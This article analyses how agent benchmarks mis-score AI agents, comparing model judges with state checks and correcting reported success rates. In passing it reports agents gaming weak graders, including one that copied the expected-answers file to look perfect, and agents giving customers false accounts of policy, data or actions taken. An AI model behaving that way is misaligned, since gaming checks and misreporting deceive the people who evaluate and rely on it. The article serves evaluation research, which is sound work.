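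Model judges are therefore not always lenient, since changing the model, the evidence or the threshold can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Side effects remain hard for the newer judges to detect too. None that Subramanian tested had an F1 above about 35% on this task.

### OpenComputer's human comparison

Wei and colleagues compared their verifiers with a model judge on 120 of OpenComputer's desktop tasks. Human annotators reviewed the same completed runs. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to matter for each criterion. It then scored the criteria from the screenshots of those steps and could request more screenshots. The verifiers checked the same criteria by reading the applications' state directly.

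| | Verifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Agreement on single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

This gap is too large to attribute to the small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the task-level results are roughly 88% to 97% for the verifier and 71% to 86% for the judge.

The difference is much smaller on single items because a task passes only if every item does. With an average of 6.9 checks per task, agreement on whole tasks would be about 0.973^6.9 ≈ 83% for the verifier and 0.922^6.9 ≈ 57% for the judge if mistakes were independent and each one changed the task's verdict. Both did better, probably because several mistakes often fall on the same task and a mistake on one item doesn't matter if the task fails on another. Even so, a grader that is right about 92% of items can be wrong about a fifth of tasks.

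Wei and colleagues attribute many of the judge's mistakes to details that are hard or impossible to see in a screenshot. In one example, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words into one. The sheet looked almost right, but a program could read each cell. In another, the evidence of failure was an error message in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only part of a terminal's history and may not show whether the file exists.

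The overall agreement figures show that the judge was less accurate. They don't separate false passes from false fails, so they don't show whether the judge would overestimate or underestimate the success rate.

### Why the two studies point different ways

One reason is that the tasks require different kinds of evidence. Breaking down the AgentRewardBench results by benchmark shows where the rules did badly:

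| Benchmark | Runs | Rules: false passes / false fails | GPT-4o judge: false passes / false fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 17 / 55 | 45 / 13 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 8 / 33 | 40 / 11 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 4 / 32 | 17 / 23 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 1 |

The judge made fewer mistakes than the rules on only two benchmarks, WebArena and AssistantBench. Many WebArena tasks and all AssistantBench tasks ask for an answer in words, which an agent can phrase in many ways. On WorkArena and WorkArena++, programs inspect ServiceNow's stored records, and the rules made slightly fewer mistakes than the judge. OpenComputer's verifiers also read stored state, so its results conflict less with AgentRewardBench's than they appear to from the overall figures.

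A check that reads the stored state can still be inaccurate. On WorkArena++, the rules marked 32 of the 52 successful runs as failures. Its tasks have several parts, which may give a check more chances to reject a run that an expert would accept.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a separate audit of 150 runs that official checks had scored as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

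The checks wrongly failed 5 of 23 WebArena runs (21.7%), 3 of 23 VisualWebArena runs (13.0%) and none of 24 WorkArena runs. Rates calculated from AgentRewardBench's counts are similar for the first two, at 24% and 15%. On OSWorld, where programs inspect files and application state, the checks wrongly failed 8 of 57 runs (14.0%). Checks of desktop state can therefore be wrong fairly often, so something else must help explain OpenComputer's low error rate.

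Task selection is part of that explanation, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that needed a visual judgement, and a judge with screenshots would have had its best chance on those. The human annotators also labelled the items on the verifier's own checklist, so their item labels would not show whether the checklist had left out something a user would care about. AgentRewardBench's experts started from the user's goal instead.

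Wei and colleagues had also repaired their verifiers before the comparison. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a language model review the results. Its verdict differed from the verifier's on at least one item in 159 tasks, and the verifier was wrong in 76 of these. An automated process then fixed 68 of the 76. In one case, the verifier for the photo program darktable checked the wrong database for tags, so it failed an agent that had added them correctly.

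These repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with people on the 120 comparison tasks from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, the verifiers would have led the judge by about 6 points instead of 15. The unrepaired verifiers agreed with people about as often as the official rules in AgentRewardBench did, although the tasks are too different to conclude much from this.

When nobody has repaired the checks in this way, a judge can be right more often than the checks on the runs where they disagree. Wan and colleagues ran a judge based on OpenAI's Codex on about 1,000 computer-use runs that already had verdicts from programmatic rules. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71. A person who reviewed these without knowing which grader gave which verdict sided with the judge on 48 and with the rules on 23. This doesn't measure either grader's overall accuracy, because nobody rechecked the runs on which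 they agreed. But it suggests that a check is worth inspecting when a good judge disagrees with it.

### Correcting a reported success rate

If a grader's error rates are known, it should be possible to calculate the true success rate from the reported one. It is better to start with sensitivity and specificity, which describe successes and failures separately. *Sensitivity*, *s*, is another name for recall, and *specificity*, *c*, is one minus the false-pass rate. The ratio of recall to precision is not suitable for this calculation, because precision depends on how many of the runs succeeded.

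Let *θ* be the true success rate and *p* the reported one. The grader passes a share *s* of the successes and a share 1 − *c* of the failures, so

*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*).

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

*p* = (*s* + *c* − 1)*θ* + (1 − *c*),

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way.

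On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge passed 106 of 119 successes and 45 of 191 failures, so *s* ≈ 0.891 and *c* ≈ 0.764. It reported a success rate of 50.0% for the GPT-4o agent. The corrected rate is

*θ* = (0.500 + 0.764 − 1) / (0.891 + 0.764 − 1) = 0.264 / 0.655 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. The experts' figure was 42.3%, so here the correction removes most of the error.

In these equations, the bias also depends on the agent's true success rate. With these error rates, the judge would report 37% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and 76% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Its reported rate would be correct only at a true rate of about 68%. It would also shrink the gaps between agents, reporting only 0.655 points for each point of true difference. For the WebArena rules, the figure is 0.449, so a true lead of ten points would be reported as four or five.

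### When the correction fails

Applying the same correction to all four agents gives much less reassuring results:

| Agent | Experts | Judge, reported | Judge, corrected | Rules, reported | Rules, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 25.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 44.3% | 29.5% | 45.9% |
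| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 6.2% | 18.4% | 21.2% |

The judge's corrected score for Llama is far less accurate than the uncorrected one, even though the test was unusually easy for the correction, because the error rates came from the same runs being corrected. Those rates are right on average across the four agents, but not for each agent.

The judge's error rates can't have been the same for every agent. It passed 41 of Qwen's runs, while the experts passed 26, so it must have passed at least 15 of Qwen's 52 failed runs, or 29%. At that rate, it would have passed about 17 of Llama's 59 failed runs. But it passed only 21 of Llama's runs in total, so it could have passed only about 4 of Llama's 17 successful ones. Either the judge passed a larger share of Qwen's failed runs than of Llama's, or it rejected most of Llama's successful runs.

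Some of this could be chance. At the average error rates, the judge should have passed about 29 of Llama's runs, give or take 3 or 4, so the actual 21 is unusually low but possible. But a real difference would not be surprising. A judge that accepts an agent's reasoning will make more false passes with an agent that confidently misdescribes the page, as Qwen did in the product example. A rule that requires an exact answer will wrongly fail more runs by agents that reply in full sentences.

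The correction also can't fix a wrong ranking when it uses the same error rates for every agent. It subtracts one number from every score and divides the results by another, so the order stays the same. Qwen remains above GPT-4o in both corrected columns, contrary to the experts' labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the assumption that error rates carry over from one model to another *judge invariance*. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. On WebArena, the correction turns a one-point error in the reported rate into an error of about 1.5 points for the GPT-4o judge and about 2.2 points for the rules.

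The formula fails at zero because the grader then passes successes and failures equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator needs a judge that does better than random guessing.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a practical example of this problem, in which agents carry out transactions for customers. The judge in its main example reported no failures. A judge that never reports a failure gives the same result whether the agent fails 1% or 30% of the time, so the formula has nothing to scale up. Only independent human labels can show how many failures the judge missed.

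The error rates have to come from human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a calibration set, using it to estimate *s* and *c*, and reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval. It also describes how to divide the labelling to make the interval as short as possible.

If error rates differ between agents, the safer option is to label some runs from each agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* discusses a method for this called PPI++, which estimates the success rate as

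*θ* = *h* + *λ*(*p*_test − *p*_cal).

Here *h* is the success rate people find in the calibration set, *p*_cal is the judge's pass rate on those same runs, and *p*_test is its pass rate on the unlabelled runs. The weight *λ* is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose people label 100 of an agent's runs and find 33 successes, while the judge passes 53 of the same 100 runs. On the agent's other runs, the judge passes 50%. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 33% + 0.6 × (50% − 53%) ≈ 31%. The judge's leniency largely cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between its two pass rates. But each new agent needs its own human labels, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

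### How grader errors affect pass^k

A grader's errors can have a much larger effect on pass^k, depending on whether they vary from attempt to attempt or always fall on the same tasks.

In the earlier example, the grader wrongly fails 5% of a perfect agent's attempts. If the mistakes are random, the agent's measured pass^k is 0.95^k. If they all come from faulty checks on 5% of the tasks, the grader always fails the agent on those tasks and always passes it on the rest, so measured pass^k is 0.95 for every k.

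| *k* | Random false fails on 5% of attempts | Faulty checks on 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 66% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a true pass^8 of 43%. Random false fails would reduce this to 29%, while faulty checks would reduce it only to 41%. The score on a single attempt would be 85.5% in both cases, so you could not tell from it which problem the benchmark had.

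The error rates measured in AgentRewardBench are higher than 5%. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge failed 11% of successful runs. A perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 40% if those errors were random and 89% if they always fell on the same tasks. The rule-based checks failed 46% of successful runs, which would give a pass^8 below 1% if the errors were random and 54% if they always fell on the same tasks.

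More generally, suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability *a*, and the grader has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* on that task. The chance that a single attempt passes is

*q* = *sa* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*).

If the attempts and the grader's errors are independent, the measured pass^k is the average of *q*^*k* over all tasks.

Pass^8, which requires all eight attempts to pass, filters out false passes that occur at random. If an agent always fails a task and the grader passes 5% of its attempts at random, the chance of eight passes in a row is practically zero. Pass@8, which needs only one success, would credit the agent with the task 34% of the time. But if the check passes every attempt at a task, repeating the task won't reveal the error.

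A program that checks a database gives the same verdict whenever the final state is the same, so its errors tend to recur on the same tasks. String checks are less predictable, because an agent may answer "Acadia National Park" in one attempt and write a full sentence in the next. A model judge is also less predictable, even if it always returns the same verdict for the same input, because it reads a different trajectory for each attempt.

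Repeated runs can point to faulty checks, and Yao and colleagues used them that way when writing τ-bench's shop tasks. Occasional failures spread across many tasks are harder to interpret, because an unreliable agent and an unreliable grader produce the same pattern. Someone has to review a sample of the failed attempts to tell which is at fault.

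## What state checks get wrong

A state check usually does exactly what its author wrote. It goes wrong when the author chose the wrong thing to compare or left something out, or when the environment has changed since it was written. These problems can raise or lower agents' scores.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing, because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks work this way. They tested an agent that stops immediately, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2% in the original experiments. The idle agent's pass^k stays at 38% for every *k*, while a real agent's usually falls as *k* grows.

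An agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and refuses deserves its pass, so τ-bench doesn't overstate every agent's ability by 38 points. But an agent that got stuck receives the same score. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 that call for a refusal. Its overall score is 60%, but it passed only 11 of the other 31 tasks, or 35%. Reporting the two groups separately would show this difference.

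WebArena has a milder version of the problem. On some impossible tasks, its GPT-4 grader accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", and an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, describes weak checks that give partial scores of over 80% to an agent that hands in a blank template or the unedited original file.

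Benchmark builders could catch most of these cases by running an idle agent before release, which costs almost nothing. Yet only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed reported a result for a trivial agent.

### Answers that match too easily

A few of τ-bench's required strings are as short as "4", so an agent that sends the customer everything in the database will include them. Zhu and colleagues report that such an agent scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. Most of its passes are on refusal tasks, which it passes because it leaves the database unchanged. The loose string matching adds 2 points on the airline tasks (one task) and 3.6 points on the shop tasks (about four tasks).

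WebArena's string search also passes an agent that lists many candidate answers, and its GPT-4 grader can accept wrong answers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and GPT-4 marked it correct. This answer was harder to grade than those in Zhou and colleagues' test of the grader, because GPT-4 also had to add two durations.

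Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's matching problems, which *WebArena Verified* later addressed, inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. That is small compared with the error from marking successful runs as failures. In AgentRewardBench, official rules recognised only 56% of the successful runs.

Checks of documents can be similarly loose. Shi and colleagues describe checks that look for the right numbers anywhere in a file, so an agent can get full marks without building a table or labelling any values. Other checks measure how much of the expected wording appears in the result, which rewards copying phrases from the instructions.

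### Correct solutions the author did not foresee

Tightening a check can make it reject good work. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) documents this in its account of how XLANG Lab repaired its OSWorld benchmark. The lab had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checking before the first release. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems, which took about ten people roughly two months to fix.

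Many of the problems came from instructions that allow more than one result. In one task, the agent must join two CSV files (tables stored as plain text), but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row. In another, the agent must double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. It can reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone, depending on how it selects the text.

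Some agents found solutions that the task designers hadn't considered. The designers had marked one task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it, but an extension does. The original check would fail an agent that used the extension and pass one that gave up.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the evaluators rather than the tasks, so that new scores would stay reasonably close to old ones. Some evaluators now accept any of several reference results. Others ignore a currency sign in a spreadsheet cell or allow a range of shades for a colour. The team also narrowed instructions that were too vague, for example by requiring the agent to use only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP.

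Both kinds of repair have drawbacks. A wider tolerance can let wrong results through, and a very specific instruction is less like what a real user would write.

The same problem recurs in OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting using email and a calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules it with a small timing offset or formatting difference gets zero, the same score as an agent that never tried. Whether that is unfair depends on the size of the offset, since a meeting at the wrong time is of little use.

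In another task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. Shi and colleagues point out that a leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1, which they call a ranking inversion. This is weak evidence of a bad check, because a stronger model can make a mistake on one task. The evidence would be stronger if someone had read the leading model's checklist and found it correct.

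### Websites that change

Some OSWorld browser tasks use live websites, and their checks look for particular elements in a page's code. When a site is redesigned, those elements may disappear, so an agent can fail the check even though it did the task correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in that section.

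The problem is real, but the 28-point figure looks too high and is better read as an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks (28.3%) were broken, so the loss could reach 28 points only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13. In XLANG Lab's later tests, the agent passed about 40% of OSWorld overall. At that rate, it would have passed about five of the 13, for a loss of 11 points in the Chrome section and less than 2 across all 369 tasks.

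Some changes affect the task itself as well as the check. One OSWorld task depended on a speed-test website's option to export results as a CSV file, and the site later removed that option. Other sites began blocking automated visitors or showing them CAPTCHAs. Tasks that involve booking something for a future date expire unless somebody updates them.

XLANG Lab's repairs included checking page addresses instead of page layouts, finding similar sites to replace those that block agents, and marking tasks likely to break again. The group also began building simulated pages. Simulated pages, such as WebArena's, are more stable, but they don't test whether an agent can cope with the websites people use today.

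Self-contained environments can also go out of date. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks for its version 2.1. Pass rates rose most on tasks where agents had failed because the environment was out of date, the computing resources were unsuitable or the task itself was badly specified. Several tasks that no agent had solved proved solvable after the repairs, so a zero pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard.

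### Errors that no check covers

A check can also pass a result with a serious error in a part that nobody thought to examine. Shi and colleagues tested how often this happens with 603 verifiers that coding models had written for office tasks. Each verifier gave full marks to the reference answer.

Checking that a verifier gives full marks to correct work is a weak test, because a program that always returned full marks would also pass. Shi and colleagues therefore took the deliverables from 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each, the kind of error that would make the document useless. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it a perfect score, and the other 13 lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

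The small drops came from weighted averaging. Suppose check *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and returns *c*ᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

*S* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) / (Σ *w*ᵢ).

If only check *j* fails, the score falls from 1 by *w*ⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢ, which is that check's share of the total weight. A financial memo might have 40 equally weighted checks, most of them for things like headings, dates and the presence of a chart. If only the headline profit is wrong, the memo still scores 39/40, or 97.5%. Adding more checks makes the score even less sensitive to the most important one.

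Checking the same answer more than once also distorts the score. In one of Scale's tasks, the verifier scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so the agent got credit for them several times.

Shi and colleagues recommend a *hard gate* for facts that must be right. If *g* is 1 when all of those facts are correct and 0 otherwise, the gated score is *g* × *S*. A memo with the wrong profit scores zero, while a memo with the right profit and a missing heading still gets partial credit. They also recommend *mutation testing*, deliberately corrupting a correct result to check that the score drops.

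The experiment used errors planted by people, so it doesn't show how often agents make such errors. It also tested verifiers that nobody had tried on bad results before. OpenComputer's builders tested and repaired their verifiers using failing cases, and those verifiers agreed with people on 94% of tasks.

Agents can also exploit weak checks, and training them on the resulting scores encourages this. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports but instead found the file of expected answers and copied from it, producing a result that looked perfect. An agent can also get a high score from a weak check without cheating, so Shi and colleagues look in the trajectory for direct evidence, such as the agent opening the answer file.

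### Corrupt successes in τ-bench

Even a check that compares the entire database cannot show how the agent reached the final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how many of τ-bench's passes are corrupt successes. They ran three agents four times on every shop and airline task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then read the policy, the expected result and the full transcript of each run, and judged whether the agent

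- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy accurately
- did what it told the customer it had done
- reported data from its tools correctly
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

Each of these six judgements, *I*₁ to *I*₆, is 1 or 0. The gated score multiplies them by τ-bench's own score *r*:

*r*_gated = *r* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × … × *I*₆.

A run passes only if it reaches the right final state without a single violation. The results fell sharply:

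| Tasks | Agent | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

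On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi under the original rule but lower under the gated one.

In one GPT-5 run, a customer, Mei Brown, falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looks up Brown's profile, which lists a regular membership, but then transfers the case to a human colleague and describes Brown as a Gold member in the summary. The run passes because the check requires only that the agent looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well approve compensation that Brown isn't entitled to.

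Kimi rebooked another customer correctly but told them that a connecting flight left at 5 pm, when it left at 11 pm. A check of the final state would not detect this error because the stored reservation was right.

### How far to trust the corrupt success figures

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, and it came out best. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them (30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral). Without the mistaken flags, the corrupt share of airline successes is still about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral.

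But the review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it could reveal false accusations but not missed violations. If GPT-5, as the judge, was more lenient towards its own runs, it would have missed more of their violations. GPT-5's lead over the other agents is therefore less certain than the existence of the problem. Reviewing a sample of unflagged runs from each agent would help settle this.

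There is less evidence for the shop tasks, because Cao and colleagues did not review all of the judge's flags on them. A random check of 150 of the judge's findings confirmed 89.3%. If GPT-5's shop runs had the same error rate, correcting the errors would raise the gated success rate only from 58% to about 60%.

A bigger concern is that the gate ignores how severe a violation is. It gives zero to an agent that carries out a forbidden action, and also to one that says basic economy tickets cannot be modified without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. Many companies would tolerate that omission. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Until somebody does so, the 27% to 78% range shows only the share of passes with at least one violation, and we can't tell from it how many would seriously harm a customer or company.

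Some of the violations may also point to wrong goal states. The list for Mistral includes a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. If the agent really made that cancellation, it changed the database, and the run could have passed only if the goal state contained the same mistake.

Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that τ-bench misses a lot of bad conduct. More than half of the errors in Kimi's and Mistral's flagged airline runs were false statements about the policy or the data, which rarely affect the score.

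### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Zhu and colleagues' *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* turns many of these problems into questions that a benchmark builder can answer before release. It covers task validity, outcome validity and how the benchmark reports its limitations. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

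Three items concern state checks directly. Zhu and colleagues scored the benchmarks as follows:

| Requirement | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal includes every state that a correct solution could reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The check covers parts of the environment that should stay unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| Trivial changes, or none at all, cannot reach the goal | No | Yes | Yes |

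Detecting unwanted changes can conflict with accepting every legitimate solution. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it detects unwanted changes but is also more likely to reject a legitimate solution that the task's author didn't expect. WebArena and OSWorld check less of the environment, so they accept harmless differences but also miss harmful ones.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, they found that one check counted a command as having run if it appeared in a log. This error had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

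However, the "yes" scores in the first row are too generous. XLANG Lab described unforeseen solutions to OSWorld tasks in the same month the checklist appeared. Zhu and colleagues also gave τ-bench credit for verified answer keys and solvable tasks because its paper describes manual checks, but Princeton now warns of known problems in nearly half of the original airline tasks. A "yes" on the checklist may mean only that the builders described a sensible procedure, so it is less informative than a "no", which usually identifies a specific weakness.

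### What τ³-bench corrected

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks have mistakes in their goal states. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists answer keys that contain the wrong passenger details, require cancelling flights that the policy says the agent must not cancel, or require issuing compensation certificates when the conditions for them aren't met. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so the agent cannot do what the key requires. An agent will fail many of these tasks if it follows the policy, and can pass by breaking the policy in the way the key requires.

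One wrong action in the answer key is enough to spoil a task. *SABER* (2025), by Alejandro Cuadron and three colleagues, compared agents' actions on τ-bench with the expected ones. Each additional deviation in the number of actions that change the database reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the shop tasks. This drop follows largely from the scoring rule, but it also means that a correct agent has little chance of passing when the key contains an extra cancellation.

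Princeton dropped the faulty tasks, which left 26 of the 50. The scores no longer include errors from those tasks, but they are less precise. For an agent that passes half of the tasks, the 95% margin of error with 26 tasks is about 19 percentage points.

Sierra repaired the tasks instead and released them in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench. Its announcement credits an audit by Amazon, called τ²-Bench Verified, and suggestions from other users, including Anthropic. The τ³-bench software page counts more than 75 fixes and says they draw on the analysis in *SABER*. They are of four main kinds:

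- removing expected actions that were wrong
- clarifying ambiguous instructions
- correcting constraints that made a task impossible
- telling the simulated customer what to do when the first choice isn't available.

Sierra also tightened some of the criteria to match the policy more closely.

According to a wiki article that summarises Sierra's notes, the fixes to τ-bench affected 27 airline tasks and 26 shop tasks. Some of the original tasks required a payment method the customer didn't have, or exchanging an item for an identical one. When Sierra reran several models, their airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 percentage points, or seven to ten of the 50 tasks. Changes in shop scores ranged from a small drop to a gain of about 5.5 points. The drop may have occurred because the new version closed loopholes.

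Airline scores from before the corrections are not comparable with scores from after them. A new model could appear 15 points better than an older one when only the answer keys had changed.

### Overstating and understating ability at once

One airline task shows how the same check can produce both false passes and false failures. A customer, Sophia Taylor, wants to cancel a basic economy booking because of a family emergency. The policy doesn't allow it, so the goal state is the unchanged database. Taylor's instructions are to ask next for a date change and then for insurance, which the policy doesn't allow either.

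In the run that Cao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 correctly refuses all three requests. It also tries to transfer Taylor, the simulated customer, to a human after Taylor has explicitly refused a transfer. It then offers a new booking on another date for $186, which the policy permits. Taylor accepts but ends the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 can make the booking.

The run passes because the database is unchanged, but the transfer was unwanted, so the pass overstates how well the agent behaved. If the conversation had continued for one more turn, the agent would have made a legitimate booking that the customer wanted. The booking would have changed the database and failed the run, which would have understated the agent's ability to help.

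These errors don't simply cancel out across a whole benchmark. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 call for a refusal and pass if the agent changes nothing, 15 have a wrong goal state that no correct solution matches, and 65 have sound checks. A strong agent can correctly do 80% of each kind, and a weak agent 40%. When either agent doesn't understand a refusal task, it gets stuck and changes nothing.

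| Tasks | Number | Strong agent: can do | Strong agent: passes | Weak agent: can do | Weak agent: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong goal state | 15 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Sound | 65 | 52 | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 72 | 40 | 46 |

The benchmark scores the strong agent 8 points too low and the weak one 6 points too high, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 26. An agent that does nothing scores 20, and a perfect agent can score at most 85.

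As agents improve, easy passes inflate their scores less, because they could do most of those tasks anyway, and wrong goal states lower their scores more. An uncorrected benchmark can therefore score early agents too high and later, better agents too low. τ-bench's airline tasks fit this pattern. In 2024, an agent that did nothing could beat GPT-4o on them, but by 2026 correcting the tasks raised the scores of the models that Sierra reran.

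## What model judges get wrong

A model judge can detect problems that no task author thought of, which is its main advantage over a state check. But it can do so only if the material it is given contains evidence of them. A judge with too little evidence may still flag many faulty runs, but for reasons unrelated to the faults.

### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi demonstrated this with a simulated support desk for an online shop. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check the customer's eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and finally reply. The refund tool works even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, so an agent can break the procedure and still refund the right amount.

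In the main experiment, a fixed script plays the agent and always follows the procedure. A second program makes one change to a correct run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the tool calls to get the tools' actual responses. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Because a program inserted every fault, all 400 labels are exact. Each faulty run has a *clean parent*, the correct run it came from.

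A fault is *silent* if the run still ends with the refund or escalation that the case requires, and *loud* if it doesn't. For example, skipping the eligibility check is silent when the shop owes the customer the full price, but loud when a restocking fee applies, because the agent then refunds too much.

One judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to its input for the original run without the fault. It therefore couldn't have detected these faults, though it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that had them.

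Mohammadi therefore measures *paired discrimination*:

*D* = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged).

A judge has *D* = 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and *D* = 0 if it flags runs with and without the fault equally often.

| Inserted fault | Silent or loud | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: *D* | Step-checking judge: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
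| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Silent | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | Silent | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Skips the eligibility check | Half of each | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | Loud | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Loud | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Silent | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

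The reply-only judge also flagged 33% of the clean runs, including 23 of the 34 clean refunds but none of the 50 clean escalations in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. This made faults that can occur only when a refund is due seem the easiest to catch.

Reporting silent and loud faults separately doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but *D* was only 0.39 for loud faults and 0.05 for silent ones. The judge would be nearly useless as an alarm, because if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only about 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

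### What checking each step adds

A second judge used the same model but received the full trajectory and instructions to check each step against the procedure. It flagged all 200 runs whose faults had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

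This judge missed most of the invented promises. It caught all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the other 42. In one run, the agent ended its reply by saying it had also cancelled the customer's subscription, but no step in the run cancelled it. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A judge may therefore check the steps carefully and still fail to compare the reply with them.

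A state check like τ-bench's would catch all 125 loud faults, because the refund or escalation in the final records would be wrong or missing. It would miss all 175 silent faults, because those runs end in the right state. Some of these runs are what Cao and colleagues call corrupt successes, such as a correct refund issued without the eligibility check. The step-checking judge caught 123 loud faults and 134 silent ones. The 41 silent faults it missed were all invented promises.

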